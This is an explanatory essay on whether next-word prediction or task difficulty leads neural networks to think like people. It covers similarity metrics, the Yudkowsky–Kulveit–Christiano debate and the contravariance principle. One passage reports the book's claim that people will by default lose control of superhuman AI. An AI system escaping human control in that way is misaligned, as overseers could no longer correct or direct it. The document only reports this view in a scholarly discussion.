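# Whether training objective or task difficulty determines if learned systems reproduce human cognition

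## What is being asked and how resemblance to people is measured

Artificial neural networks now write prose, label photographs and solve mathematical problems. Researchers do not know whether networks do these things similarly to people, and they disagree about what determines the resemblance. Some emphasize the training objective, the quantity that training improves. They expect a network to think like a person only if that quantity resembles what evolution and experience fit people to do. Others emphasize task difficulty, because a hard task may have so few good solutions that brains and machines arrive at similar ones. A third group gives more weight to boundedness, the limits on memory, data, time and computation under which a system works.

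One much-discussed claim combines training objective and task difficulty. In the essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that GPT models, which OpenAI first trains to predict the next word of a text, have a task "different from and harder than the task of being a human". Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do.

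Training objective and task difficulty can vary independently. Predicting the next digit in an endless alternation of 0 and 1 is nothing like human life but trivially easy, while naming the objects in badly blurred photographs is an ordinary human task made harder. The two factors may even have opposite effects on resemblance. Under Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, harder tasks are solved by a smaller and less varied set of systems, so difficulty would be a reason to expect resemblance. In a review under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader objected that an argument for different thinking rests mostly on the task being different, and that difficulty adds little. An experiment can settle such a dispute only if it varies one factor while holding the other constant.

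### Networks, losses and objectives

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the activity of the units before it by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The last layer's activity is the output. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, divide any study of such networks into a learning problem, an architecture and a training algorithm. The architecture is the number of layers and units and the pattern of connections between them. The learning problem consists of training data, such as photographs with their correct labels, and a loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the targets.

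The weights start at random values. The usual training algorithm then takes a handful of examples, computes for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

Δθ = −η · ∂L/∂θ

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. After many such steps, the network performs the task more or less well.

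The training objective is the quantity these steps improve. In next-word prediction, the loss on a single word is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and 4.6 when p is one hundredth. In reinforcement learning, the quantity is a total of rewards, such as points for leaving a maze. Objective and data are separate choices, since the same next-word objective can be used with nursery rhymes or chess records. The objective also does not fully determine what a network learns. Yang and Wang note that a network with enough units can in theory approximate any function, but that real networks are limited in size and training may miss a good solution even where one exists.

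### Three senses of difficulty

Yudkowsky's essay supplies a useful example. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list whose lines give the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Take the line "2021, 43, 47", from a list in which every prime has two digits and the smaller comes first. A system that has seen only 2021 must predict 43. (Once 43 is in view, 47 takes only a division.)

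*Difficulty in the limit* is how hard it would be to perform the task perfectly. Perfectly predicting all such lists requires factoring every number in them, and nobody knows a method that would let ordinary computers factor products of two primes with hundreds of digits in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky does not expect GPT models to manage it either.

*Difficulty at a level* is how hard it is to reach a stated performance. A network that has learned only that a two-digit prime comes next can spread its probability evenly over the 21 candidates, for a loss of ln 21, about 3.0. The smaller prime factor of 2021 cannot exceed the square root, about 45, and cannot be below 21, because the larger is at most 97. Only six primes fit, so the network can reduce its loss to ln 6, about 1.8, without factoring. Such lines are also so rare that a network could fail on all of them and still have a low average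 loss over the whole internet. A critic commenting under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* suspected that comparing the hardness of two tasks as such was a "type error", and suggested that the essay might mean a task together with a performance threshold.

*Constraint strength*, the sense of difficulty that matters to the convergence theories, is how few of the available systems can perform the task. If the list is short and the network is large, memorising the lines works as well as factoring, and many different systems reach zero loss. If the list is endless and the network is small, memorising no longer works. Even then, there is more than one way to factor, so a task can be extremely hard in the limit and still allow different solutions.

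In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) quantify this third sense of difficulty. For networks of a given overall design, they measure it as the smallest number of units in a layer that must have a real nonlinear effect on the next layer for the loss to fall to a stated value ε. A task's difficulty is therefore defined only for a chosen level of performance.

### Behaviour, representation and procedure

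A system that "thinks like a person" may resemble people in its behaviour (its choices and errors), its representations (the patterns of internal activity with which a brain or network responds to inputs), or its procedure (the steps of its computation). Resemblance in one does not guarantee resemblance in another.

Different methods can produce the same answer, as factoring 2021 shows. Trial division divides 2021 by each prime in turn until it reaches the fourteenth, 43, which divides it evenly. Fermat's method looks for a square that exceeds the number by another square. The first candidate, 45² = 2025, exceeds 2021 by 4, or 2², so 2021 = (45 − 2)(45 + 2) = 43 × 47. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, make the same point with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting procedures that always return the same result. They conclude that similar output is necessary but not sufficient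 for a similar strategy.

A tight limit on steps exposes the difference between the two procedures. Trial division factors 1067 (11 × 97) at the fifth prime, while Fermat's method needs 22 candidate squares. With a limit of ten steps, trial division factors 1067 but fails on 2021, and Fermat's method does the reverse. The two procedures are therefore equally accurate on this pair of numbers, even though they fail on different ones.

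In *A neural network walks into a lab*, Ma and Peters (2020) urge researchers to compare networks with people on more than accuracy. By their fullest criterion, a network behaves like people if it gives each response r to every stimulus s with about the same probability as they do: p_human(r|s) ≈ p_network(r|s). Because these probabilities are often hard to estimate, they recommend partial comparisons, such as which categories a system confuses, how long it takes to respond and how its performance changes as it learns.

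The reasons a system gives for its answers are also behaviour. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. The models often reached similar verdicts to people, but their justifications followed patterns of wording, whereas people referred to facts, past events and experience. Quattrociocchi concludes that the models' reasons bear no resemblance to human reasoning. This goes further than the evidence, because the experiment examined the justifications the models wrote, not the computation behind their ratings.

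The four measures below deal with behaviour and representations. Any conclusion about procedure is an inference from them.

### Agreement on errors

Suppose a person and a network label the same 100 photographs and each gets 80 right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 photographs and both wrong on about 4, an agreement of 68% by chance alone. Now suppose that they are both wrong on 12. Then they are both right on 72, and they agree on 84. The score of Geirhos and colleagues, which they call error consistency, divides the excess over chance by the largest excess possible:

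κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means both fail on exactly the same photographs. The score doesn't depend on what the wrong answers were, so it counts as agreement if one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a lorry.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as the share of responses that one party would have to copy from the other to produce their agreement, if it answered independently the rest of the time. This interpretation applies when both parties are equally accurate. In the example, the network behaves as if it had copied half of the person's responses.

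When the accuracies differ, the score cannot reach 1. If the person is right on 95% of photographs and the network on 60%, κ cannot exceed about 0.15, even if the network fails on every photograph that the person gets wrong. If exactly one of them is perfect, the score is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy, and if both are perfect, it is undefined. Klein and colleagues therefore advise choosing stimuli on which people are right half the time. The score is also noisy. Even with 400 trials, its 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the gap between people and machines in an influential benchmark. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed published comparisons, the general gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

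A low score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, because two people with the same strategy will also disagree if many of their errors are momentary lapses. Geirhos and colleagues measured this baseline in three experiments with altered pictures. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, and sixteen standard image-recognition networks agreed with one another even more. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three experiments, which is good evidence that they use different strategies. High agreement would be weaker evidence of the same strategy, particularly for language models, whose training objective rewards predicting human mistakes. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who accurately portrays a person's errors without being error-prone herself.

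### Odd-one-out choices

In this task, a participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The choice is easy for cat, dog and candelabra, but harder for knife, table and candelabra. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses such judgments on THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Its data consisted of 1.46 million responses from 5,301 people. The database has since grown to 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 participants, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

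The researchers infer a network's choice from its internal activity. They feed it the three pictures, record the activity of one layer for each, and measure how similar each pair of patterns is by its cosine, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If a layer has two units, with activity (4, 1) for the cat, (3, 1) for the dog and (1, 5) for the candelabra, the cosine is about 1.0 for cat and dog, 0.4 for cat and candelabra, and 0.5 for dog and candelabra. Cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the candelabra counts as the network's odd one out.

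Guessing matches the human choice a third of the time. The best achievable score is far below 100% because people disagree with each other. The researchers who collected the data estimated it at 67.22%, based on 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets. A network that scores 50% is about halfway between chance and that maximum.

A high score indicates that the layer groups objects much as people do, but it doesn't show how the network arrived at the grouping or whether the network's outputs use it. A low score is also ambiguous. Muttenthaler and colleagues substantially raised agreement, even on pictures held out from the fitting, by learning a linear reweighting of the network's activity from human choices. The networks therefore already contained much of what people attend to, but with the wrong emphasis. The choice of layer also affects the score, and for some networks Muttenthaler and colleagues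 report the better of two layers.

### Linear prediction of brain responses

For this measure, researchers show the same pictures to a network and to an animal or person whose brain activity they record. They try to predict the activity at each recording site (an electrode or a small volume of tissue in a scan) from a weighted sum of the activity of network units, such as 0.7 times one unit's activity plus 0.2 times another's. They fit the weights on some of the pictures and test the predictions on the others.

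Good predictions mean that a weighted sum of the network's units can recover the information the site carries, even if no single unit matches the site. For example, if one system's two units carry x and y, and another's carry x + y and x − y, each system predicts the other perfectly, but no unit in the first matches a unit in the second. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish this linear match from a stricter unit-level match, in which single units correspond up to a change of scale. They argue that hard tasks eliminate the difference between the two in networks without spare units.

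Yamins and Nayebi report that untrained networks with random weights often predict brain responses substantially better than chance, though usually less well than trained ones. Part of the match therefore comes from the architecture, so crediting the objective or the task requires comparing a trained network with an untrained copy of itself. They also report that early layers best match early visual areas and late layers best match late ones, though they concede that this ordering is not universal. They use the ordering to answer the objection that a weighted sum over thousands of units can fit almost anything, arguing that flexibility alone would not produce it.

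### Representational similarity analysis

The last measure, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitted weights. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes it as characterising a representation by the distances between the activity patterns that a set of stimuli evokes. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* offers an analogy: Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo differ enormously in area, but that alone does not mean that their layouts differ.

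The procedure, which *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* applies to 24 objects, has two steps. The first is to compute how dissimilar the patterns are for every pair of objects (276 pairs for 24 objects), separately for the brain recordings and for a network layer. The second is to compute the rank correlation between the two lists of dissimilarities. Suppose the brain distances for cat–dog, dog–hammer and cat–hammer are 1, 5 and 6, and the network distances are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The order is the same, so the correlation is perfect even though the units differ. Human judgments can replace brain recordings. Muttenthaler and colleagues use data from people who arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together.

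This analysis and linear prediction can disagree about the same network. Multiplying one unit's activity by ten can leave the linear prediction as good as before, because the fitted weight shrinks to a tenth, but it changes the distances and may lower the rank correlation. The choice of stimuli matters at least as much. With twelve animals and twelve tools, any system that separates animals from tools will score well, regardless of how it distinguishes one animal from another.

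## Whether predicting text is a different and harder task than being human

Measures of how closely a system resembles human cognition give no reason to expect or doubt that resemblance in advance, but the problem that shaped the system might. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach to large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Its method is called the teleological approach, after the Greek *telos*, or goal. A researcher works out what problem a system developed to solve and uses that to predict what it will do well and badly.

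### Explaining a system by the problem that shaped it

McCoy and colleagues illustrate the approach with Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later. Its relative the scrub jay depends much less on buried seeds. Someone who knew this but nothing about either bird's brain would expect the nutcracker to have the better memory for places. Balda and Kamil tested both species in 1989 and found that it does.

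This kind of analysis is at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes the problem a system solves without specifying the steps it takes to solve it. McCoy and colleagues define such a problem by three factors they take from the psychologist John Anderson: the system's goal, its environment, and its computational limitations. For GPT models, the goal is next-word prediction, the environment is internet text, and the limitations are those of the Transformer, the network design these models use.

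A change in any of the factors can cause trouble. People get back pain partly because they walk upright on a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. They overeat because a taste for fat evolved where fat was scarce. They also have a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, a flaw in how the eye is built. McCoy and colleagues expect similar quirks in language models. In their view, a model doing mathematics is still a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems".

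The approach yields predictions even for tasks in which probability should play no role. Suppose a user asks a model to decode "ejnf" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. The answer is "dime". By Bayes' rule, choosing the most probable output for a given input amounts to choosing the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

If the model has learned the cipher perfectly, P(ejnf | time) is 0, so it rules out "time". But if it has learned the cipher imperfectly, P(ejnf | dime) might be 0.9 and P(ejnf | time) might be 0.1. If "time" is also 50 times as common in text as "dime", multiplying each probability by the word's relative frequency gives 0.9 for "dime" and 5 for "time", so the model answers "time". This is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decode common sentences more accurately than improbable ones.

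They claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it computed these two probabilities, not that it actually does. They also claim only that improbable tasks are harder for models, not that models cannot do them. They leave out instruction tuning, the later training in which developers adjust a model to follow requests, because they conjecture that the much longer phase of next-word prediction does more to form the model's basic nature.

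So the teleological approach gives reason to expect different errors where the human problem and the model's problem differ, but it provides little evidence about the procedures behind them. The bird example also shows how narrow such a difference can be. Nutcrackers and jays differ in one kind of memory that one of them needs more, but this isn't taken to mean that they think in alien ways.

### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

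In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky draws a much stronger conclusion from the training problem. His premise is that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. The prime-factor list was one of his examples. Another uses a hash function, which scrambles any text into a fixed-length string and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

Suppose someone picks eight random lowercase letters as a password, computes the hash, and posts the hash followed by the password. The writer computes only one hash. A system that has read the hash and must predict the password has 26⁸ candidates to consider, about 209 billion. It can hash them one by one until it finds a match, which takes about 104 billion attempts on average, or it can assign them all equal probability and incur a loss of about 26 nats.

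The difficulty comes from the order of the words. If the password came before the hash, the predictor would only have to do what the writer did. One reader of the essay made the more general argument that if texts always gave causes before effects, a predictor would not need to outdo the process that generated them, but texts often state an outcome before explaining it.

Yudkowsky contrasts GPT models with generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates examples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network could choose its own password and hash it, as the human writer did. He concludes that GPT models have a much harder task. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on language models at OpenAI, objected that this holds only if the network can generate any text. If it has to continue a given text convincingly, he argued, its task is harder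 than next-word prediction. A network given a hash must produce the matching password, and it gets no credit for spreading probability across several candidates.

Hashes are rare, but ordinary text also records things its writers did not have to work out. Yudkowsky mentions news stories and the results sections of scientific papers. He and Nate Soares give a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, an online supplement to their 2025 book. A report describes a patient's confusion and tremors and then gives the ammonia level in the blood. The doctor only had to copy this measurement, while the model has to predict it from the symptoms. In the example, the model assigns a probability of 70% to "elevated" and 20% to "normal", and the next word is "normal". The loss on that word is 1.6, compared with 0.36 if the word had been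 "elevated".

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars in the late 1500s without discovering the laws behind them. A model that had to predict each entry in his journal would do better the more accurately it could work out the planet's motion, so Brahe's ignorance of the laws doesn't limit how well the model can do.

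These examples show that a system trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it. Many people believe it cannot, and a reader who defended the essay reported hearing this from skilled engineers at Google. There are also more ordinary reasons. In the discussion *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?*, one participant points out that individual writers make random errors, as well as systematic ones because each knows only part of what is relevant. If writers get a certain fact right 60% of the time and scatter their errors over many wrong answers, a model that predicts them perfectly will give the right answer a probability of 60%. A user who always takes the model's most probable answer will then do better than a typical writer.

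Yudkowsky's main critics accept that the prediction objective would still reward improvement beyond human ability. But a real network may never reach that level, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. In an answer drafted in early 2025, they wrote that language models did not yet seem to have surpassed the humans they learned from, and they later added a note that some had begun to do new mathematics. That progress is weak evidence of what prediction alone can achieve, because developers now also train models to solve problems correctly.

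### Predicting an error and making it

The other premise is that predicting human errors differs from making them. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It site, expands Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress into a longer story. The actress learns to predict each drunk in a bar individually, while someone keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions. If an adjustment made her drunk, she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Her predictions would get worse, and further adjustments would make her sober again.

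In the essay, Yudkowsky also thinks that identifying the writer is a hard part of prediction, not an easy step that comes before simulating that person. Someone making up nonsense words can easily say the next one, but a predictor has to infer from the earlier words who is speaking and what that person will say, which is hard. He compares this to predicting how a flint handaxe will chip. A person who does this well doesn't do it by becoming like a handaxe and then choosing which handaxe to be.

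The actress story shows that predicting a state of mind does not require being in it. But drunkenness is a convenient example because it impairs nearly everything, including prediction, and much of human thought is not an impairment. A model that has to predict correct sums does better if it can add, and the story doesn't rule out that it adds as people do. The actress is also human, so her case shows only that a predictor need not share a person's temporary state. It leaves open whether the predictor's ordinary thinking is like a person's.

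Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who wrote the most detailed criticism of the essay, divides errors into random and systematic ones. He thinks predicting a person's random errors is about as feasible as predicting a lottery. He argues that the simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that caused them. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger writes 52 − 38 = 26 and 71 − 45 = 34. A network could memorise thousands of such answers, but it would need far less capacity to apply the pupil's faulty rule.

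Such a network would contain a human procedure but wouldn't always use it. It could apply the faulty rule when predicting that pupil and a correct rule elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this when they say the actress might develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk. Christiano's position is similar. He agrees that "work out whom to simulate, then simulate them" is probably a poor description of what GPT models do, but thinks much of their ability may still come from copying human thought processes.

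The premise therefore holds for the system as a whole but fails for some of its parts. Someone worried about a model's motives needs to know whether the whole system resembles a person, while the part that does the subtraction is what matters when comparing the steps a model and a pupil use to subtract.

### Kulveit's reply: brains predict too

Yudkowsky concludes from these premises that GPT models are unlikely to think like people. Kulveit rejects the comparison with being human on which this conclusion rests. He says that brains, among other things, minimise errors in predicting sensory input. With unlimited resources, he argues, that task is as general and as difficult as predicting the internet, and either amounts to understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. He gives the example of a friend who helped analyse the particle collisions that revealed the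 Higgs boson. To make sense of what appeared on a screen, the friend's brain had to predict the combined result of a vast number of collisions, as recorded by a complicated system of detectors and computers.

If the unbounded tasks are equally hard, difficulty cannot distinguish people from GPT models. Kulveit says they differ in the data they have to predict, their architecture, and the ways they are bounded. Both face a problem of "cognitive economy", which is how to use limited computation to reduce prediction error the most.

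Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the invented phrase "morvelkainen blaambla ringa" and gives a probability of 20% to the next invented word, "mongo". Suppose a lesser system gives it one in a million. Matching the mind's prediction would cut the system's loss on that word from 13.8 to 1.6, but would lower its average loss over a billion words of training text by only about 0.00000001. A bounded system would use its capacity for something else. Yudkowsky writes that the loss function would "like" the model to predict the word, but Kulveit replies that this reveals very little about what a model will learn; some people are motivated to predict lottery numbers, and that doesn't show that they can.

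Others have independently supported the view that the brain is a predictor. According to Antikythera's *Transformers*, any sufficiently capable predictor that evolves will learn to infer hidden variables that help it generalise, such as hunger, pain or the presence of a predator. These variables also explain much of what people write, which suggests why a text predictor might resemble people, although it has no body to feed. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* objects more generally that even if every mental activity is a form of prediction, people predict their own movements, sensations and the bodily conditions they must keep stable, not the next word or word piece.

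This objection does little to weaken Kulveit's case, because he already counts the data among the differences. It does show that his reply counters Yudkowsky's claim that predicting text is harder than being human, but not the claim that it is different. In Anderson's terms, he treats the goals as alike at the most general level and attributes the difference to the environment and the computational limitations. How alike the goals are is open to dispute. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, which good prediction serves only indirectly. People also act to change what they will perceive, whereas a network being trained on next-word prediction has no influence over the text.

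Yudkowsky replied that he meant "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". He had not compared that task with all the work one could attribute to a brain. He later added that he was answering people who think that imitating human text cannot produce abilities humans lack. He agreed that doing the training task perfectly would not be harder than perfectly doing the tasks people evolved to solve.

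Kulveit agreed that the people Yudkowsky had in mind are wrong, but said that the argument against them could be simpler. Text is a model's sensory input, and the whole universe generates that input, so the task of predicting it isn't limited to human level. He also asked what "tasks humans evolved to solve" covers, and whether it includes landing on the Moon. Kulveit, who had called the comparison with being human a "type error", now considered realistic levels of performance at the two tasks. A typical person predicts the activity of the eye's light receptors well enough to get through the day, while GPT-4 predicts text as well as GPT-4 does. Each would fail at the other's task, so neither can be ranked above the other. Similarly, a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which no person can do, but this shows very little about the phone.

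Kulveit thought it more useful to ask where the two sets of skills differ. He considered GPT-4 superhuman in breadth because it modelled the writing of all humanity. He compared it to Amazon's recommendation system, which serves hundreds of millions of customers, though a person who had studied one customer closely would probably recommend products to that customer better than the system would. He also noted that GPT-4 needed more data than people do to learn a pattern.

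Kulveit is right on the narrow logical point that Yudkowsky's clarified claim is true but too weak to support the conclusion. The claim implies that a *perfect* predictor of text would have to do things no person can do, but not that an imperfect predictor does them, or that it does ordinary things in an unusual way. In Kulveit's alternative, differences in boundedness and architecture can lead a system to think as a person would, or to predict people in a highly unhuman way. Until someone specifies which limits lead to which outcome, this theory is compatible with any result.

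### Difficulty far below the limit

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, that it will think very differently from people, and that in the limit it will become much smarter than they are. But he thinks the difficulty of the task adds little to the argument, because a model can keep improving almost indefinitely and current models still have a long way to go.

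His illustration is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in that sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries. But if a trained system wins 33% of its games, it could do as well by choosing at random, so the difficulty of perfect play explains nothing about that system.

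GPT models predict text far better than random guessing, so the analogy is not exact. A model that predicts medical reports well has learned something about medicine. But the relevant difficulty for such a model is that of reaching a given level of performance, and whether predicting text is harder than being human depends on that level.

| What one compares | Which task is harder |
|---|---|
| Perfect text prediction with being an actual human | Text prediction, according to both Yudkowsky and Christiano |
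| Perfect performance at both | Neither, if the human task is to predict the senses (Kulveit). Probably the human task, if it is to maximise genetic fitness (Christiano) |
| GPT-4's level at text with the human level at the human task | No clear order (Kulveit). Probably the human task, by a wide margin (Christiano) |

Only the first row supports the claim that predicting text is harder, and it compares perfect prediction with ordinary human performance. Even if text prediction were harder in all three rows, the inference from a harder task to a different way of thinking would be doubtful. Multiplying six-digit numbers is harder than multiplying three-digit numbers, but the same written method works for both. The inference requires showing that human methods stop working at the level of performance the model has reached. They clearly fail for hashes, but so has every other method anyone has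 tried. For most of what people write, Yudkowsky's essay does not show that human methods fail at that level.

### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to these questions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. In the online supplement, they use the two parts of the 2023 argument separately. The claim that prediction is harder than being human appears in the medical example, where it supports the claim that prediction can lead beyond human ability. They base the case for unhuman thinking only on the difference between the tasks, since predicting many kinds of people is different work from being one of them.

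They also give reasons that the essay lacked. People can predict one another's anger by becoming a little angry themselves, because human brains share a basic structure and one can serve as a template for another. A language model has no such template, so it must learn to predict human minds from scratch, and its architecture is very different from a brain's. They also argue that good prediction under uncertainty seldom looks like a detailed rehearsal of the event. In the medical example, a single imagined patient has either raised or normal ammonia, but the model needs a probability for each.

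This version is better than the original because it no longer depends on ranking the tasks by difficulty. It is also closer to Kulveit's view, since he listed a system's starting point and architecture among the factors that would decide the matter. But he considers convergence a real possibility, while they expect something "that isn't very human-like at all" behind the mask.

Their reasons make that expectation plausible without establishing it. A network that starts without a template may build one during training if that is the most efficient way to predict people, just as it may learn the pupil's rule for subtraction. The point about uncertainty counts against a single detailed simulation, but not against weighing possibilities in a human-like way, as doctors do. The argument also concerns only models trained solely to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that developers now add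 other kinds of training, but hold that anyone who expects deliberate training in humanlike behaviour to make a model humanlike inside needs further arguments.

### Thinking in order to predict people, or by way of predicting them

Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting what a person would say. The training objective does not determine the answer.

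Suppose a model has to name the likely winner of an election from a news report. It might weigh the evidence internally, using whatever methods it learned in training, and then output a name. The useful thinking then happens before the prediction and helps produce it. Or the model might predict, word by word, how a careful analyst would reason about the report, and take the name from the end of that text. In that case, the conclusion is good because the analyst's steps are good, and those steps work for the model for the same reasons they work for people.

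Christiano proposed a test in which a researcher asks a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, then asks the same model to predict a person thinking step by step about what will happen next. To the extent that the second method gives better answers, a significant part of the model's ability depends on reproducing human reasoning. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects. A model predicting directly can use a great deal of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he thought copying human steps was the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work.

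He did not think this would last forever. A model that predicted text almost perfectly would gain nothing from human reasoning steps except the small amount of extra computation from writing them out. But he expected AI to transform society well before that point, so the balance between the two is still an empirical question.

The extra computation complicates the test even for models far from the limit, because a network runs once for every word it writes. If a model is right about 60% of stories when it answers at once and 70% when it first writes 200 words of reasoning, the gain could come from the reasoning or from running about 200 more times. To attribute it to humanlike reasoning, a researcher would need a comparison in which the model writes equally long text that doesn't follow human reasoning. McCoy and colleagues offer a third explanation. They note that step-by-step prompting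 can substantially improve accuracy, and they interpret this sensitivity to prompting as a further sign of next-word prediction.

Finding no gain from asking a model to write out the steps would also be ambiguous. Kulveit suspected that GPT-4 had discovered some of its algorithms because they help to predict text, and had absorbed others because human writing implicitly contains them. A model that had thoroughly absorbed a human method could carry it out internally and answer at once, so writing out the steps would add nothing even though its procedure was entirely human.

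## Why hard tasks might force different systems to the same solution

Kulveit and Christiano both thought that a text predictor might pick up human methods, but neither could say when it would. One reason to expect it is that a task may leave little choice of method. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the psychologist and computer scientist Daniel Yamins developed this idea in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) to explain a surprising result about vision. Networks trained only to label photographs, without any brain recordings, predicted the activity of neurons in several visual areas of the monkey brain. Cao and Yamins argue that this would be an extraordinary coincidence unless recognising objects is so demanding that any system able to do it must work in a similar way.

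### What "harder" means in the contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. A harder task imposes more constraints, so fewer systems satisfy them. Cao and Yamins themselves call this a tautology. Whether a particular task is constraining enough to make its solutions alike is an empirical question.

Their example contrasts sorting photographs into 1,000 kinds of object with telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background. A network could tell a square from a triangle by counting dark pixels, by looking for a right angle, or by checking one well-chosen spot. None of these tricks would help it recognise a dog from any side and at any distance. (Read strictly, even this pair doesn't fit the definition, since a network with 1,000 object labels has no label for a square. One has to allow it a new output layer.)

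Adding demands to a task can reduce the number of systems that solve it. Suppose every available system outputs ax + by, where x and y are its inputs and a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 9. There are 100 such systems. Task B is to output 9 when both inputs are 1. Ten systems do this, from a = 0, b = 9 to a = 9, b = 0. Task A also requires an output of 13 when x is 2 and y is 1. Only the system with a = 4 and b = 5 meets both demands, so two laboratories that solved task A separately would have built the same system.

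However, having fewer solutions does not always make them more alike. Suppose the second demand is instead that the output must depend on only one of the two inputs. Then only (0, 9) and (9, 0) remain of the ten solutions, but the average difference in a between two solutions has risen from 3.7 to 9. The argument about brains depends on solutions becoming more alike, and the definition guarantees only that there are fewer of them.

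Cao and Yamins expect systems to reach different solutions if their tasks or resources differ. Brains and artificial networks differ in materials, speed and energy supply, and a brain also has to grow. Evolution may also have happened to find one of several good solutions to a task, and a biologist who sees only that one cannot easily tell whether it was the only one possible.

Cao and Yamins give suggestive but not strong evidence that object recognition is highly constraining. They point out that researchers tried many methods that failed, and that evolution and computer vision arrived at similar solutions. But the failures show that solutions are hard to find, and a vast space could still contain many of them. The two similar solutions were also not fully independent, since Cao and Yamins acknowledge that the engineers' designs go back to ideas from neuroscience.

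Neuroscientists often study the simplest version of a task first. Cao and Yamins advise against this because a simple task can be solved in ways that no brain uses. They suggest using a natural, difficult task instead, or a network only just large enough to solve the simple one.

### Text prediction and being human

By this definition, neither predicting text nor being human is the harder task. Kulveit pointed out that GPT-4 and a typical person would each fail at the other's task, so neither task's set of solutions contains the other's.

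Under this definition, Yudkowsky's phrase "different from and harder than" also counts against his conclusion. If text prediction were harder in this sense, every successful predictor could also do the human task. If that task allows only a narrow range of solutions, the predictors would have to resemble people.

The principle supports expecting resemblance only on tasks that people and models share. A reader of "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big" has to work out that "it" means the trophy, and so does a model that predicts the next sentence well. If few methods work for all such sentences, readers and models probably use similar ones. The principle gives no reason to expect resemblance in inferring a password from its hash, which people cannot do, or in keeping one's balance, which a text predictor never has to do.

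Making tasks harder does not push two systems toward the same solution if the added requirements differ. Suppose both systems must do task B, which is to output 9 when both inputs are 1. One must also output 13 when x is 2 and y is 1, while the other must output 16 for that input. The first system's only solution is a = 4 and b = 5, and the second's is a = 7 and b = 2. Both systems now have a harder task than B, but their solutions differ. A person and a language model could likewise handle pronouns differently because the other things they have to do favour different methods.

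### From a match between layers to a match between units

The informal principle does not specify how much resemblance a given amount of difficulty produces. Yamins and Nayebi try to quantify this with theorems about pairs of networks with similar layered designs. The theorems cover two nonlinear functions that a unit can apply to its weighted sum z: ReLU, which is max(0, z), and softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU given by ln(1 + eᶻ).

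Two layers have a *weak match* if a linear map that loses no information converts one network's sums into the other's for every input in the task:

z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

A *strong match* is the unit-level match described earlier, in which this map pairs the units one to one (for softplus, without rescaling).

The first main theorem states that if two networks match weakly at two adjacent layers, the units that the task uses in the earlier layer must match strongly. For ReLU, the proof relies on the bend in the function at z = 0, which a linear map can neither remove nor move.

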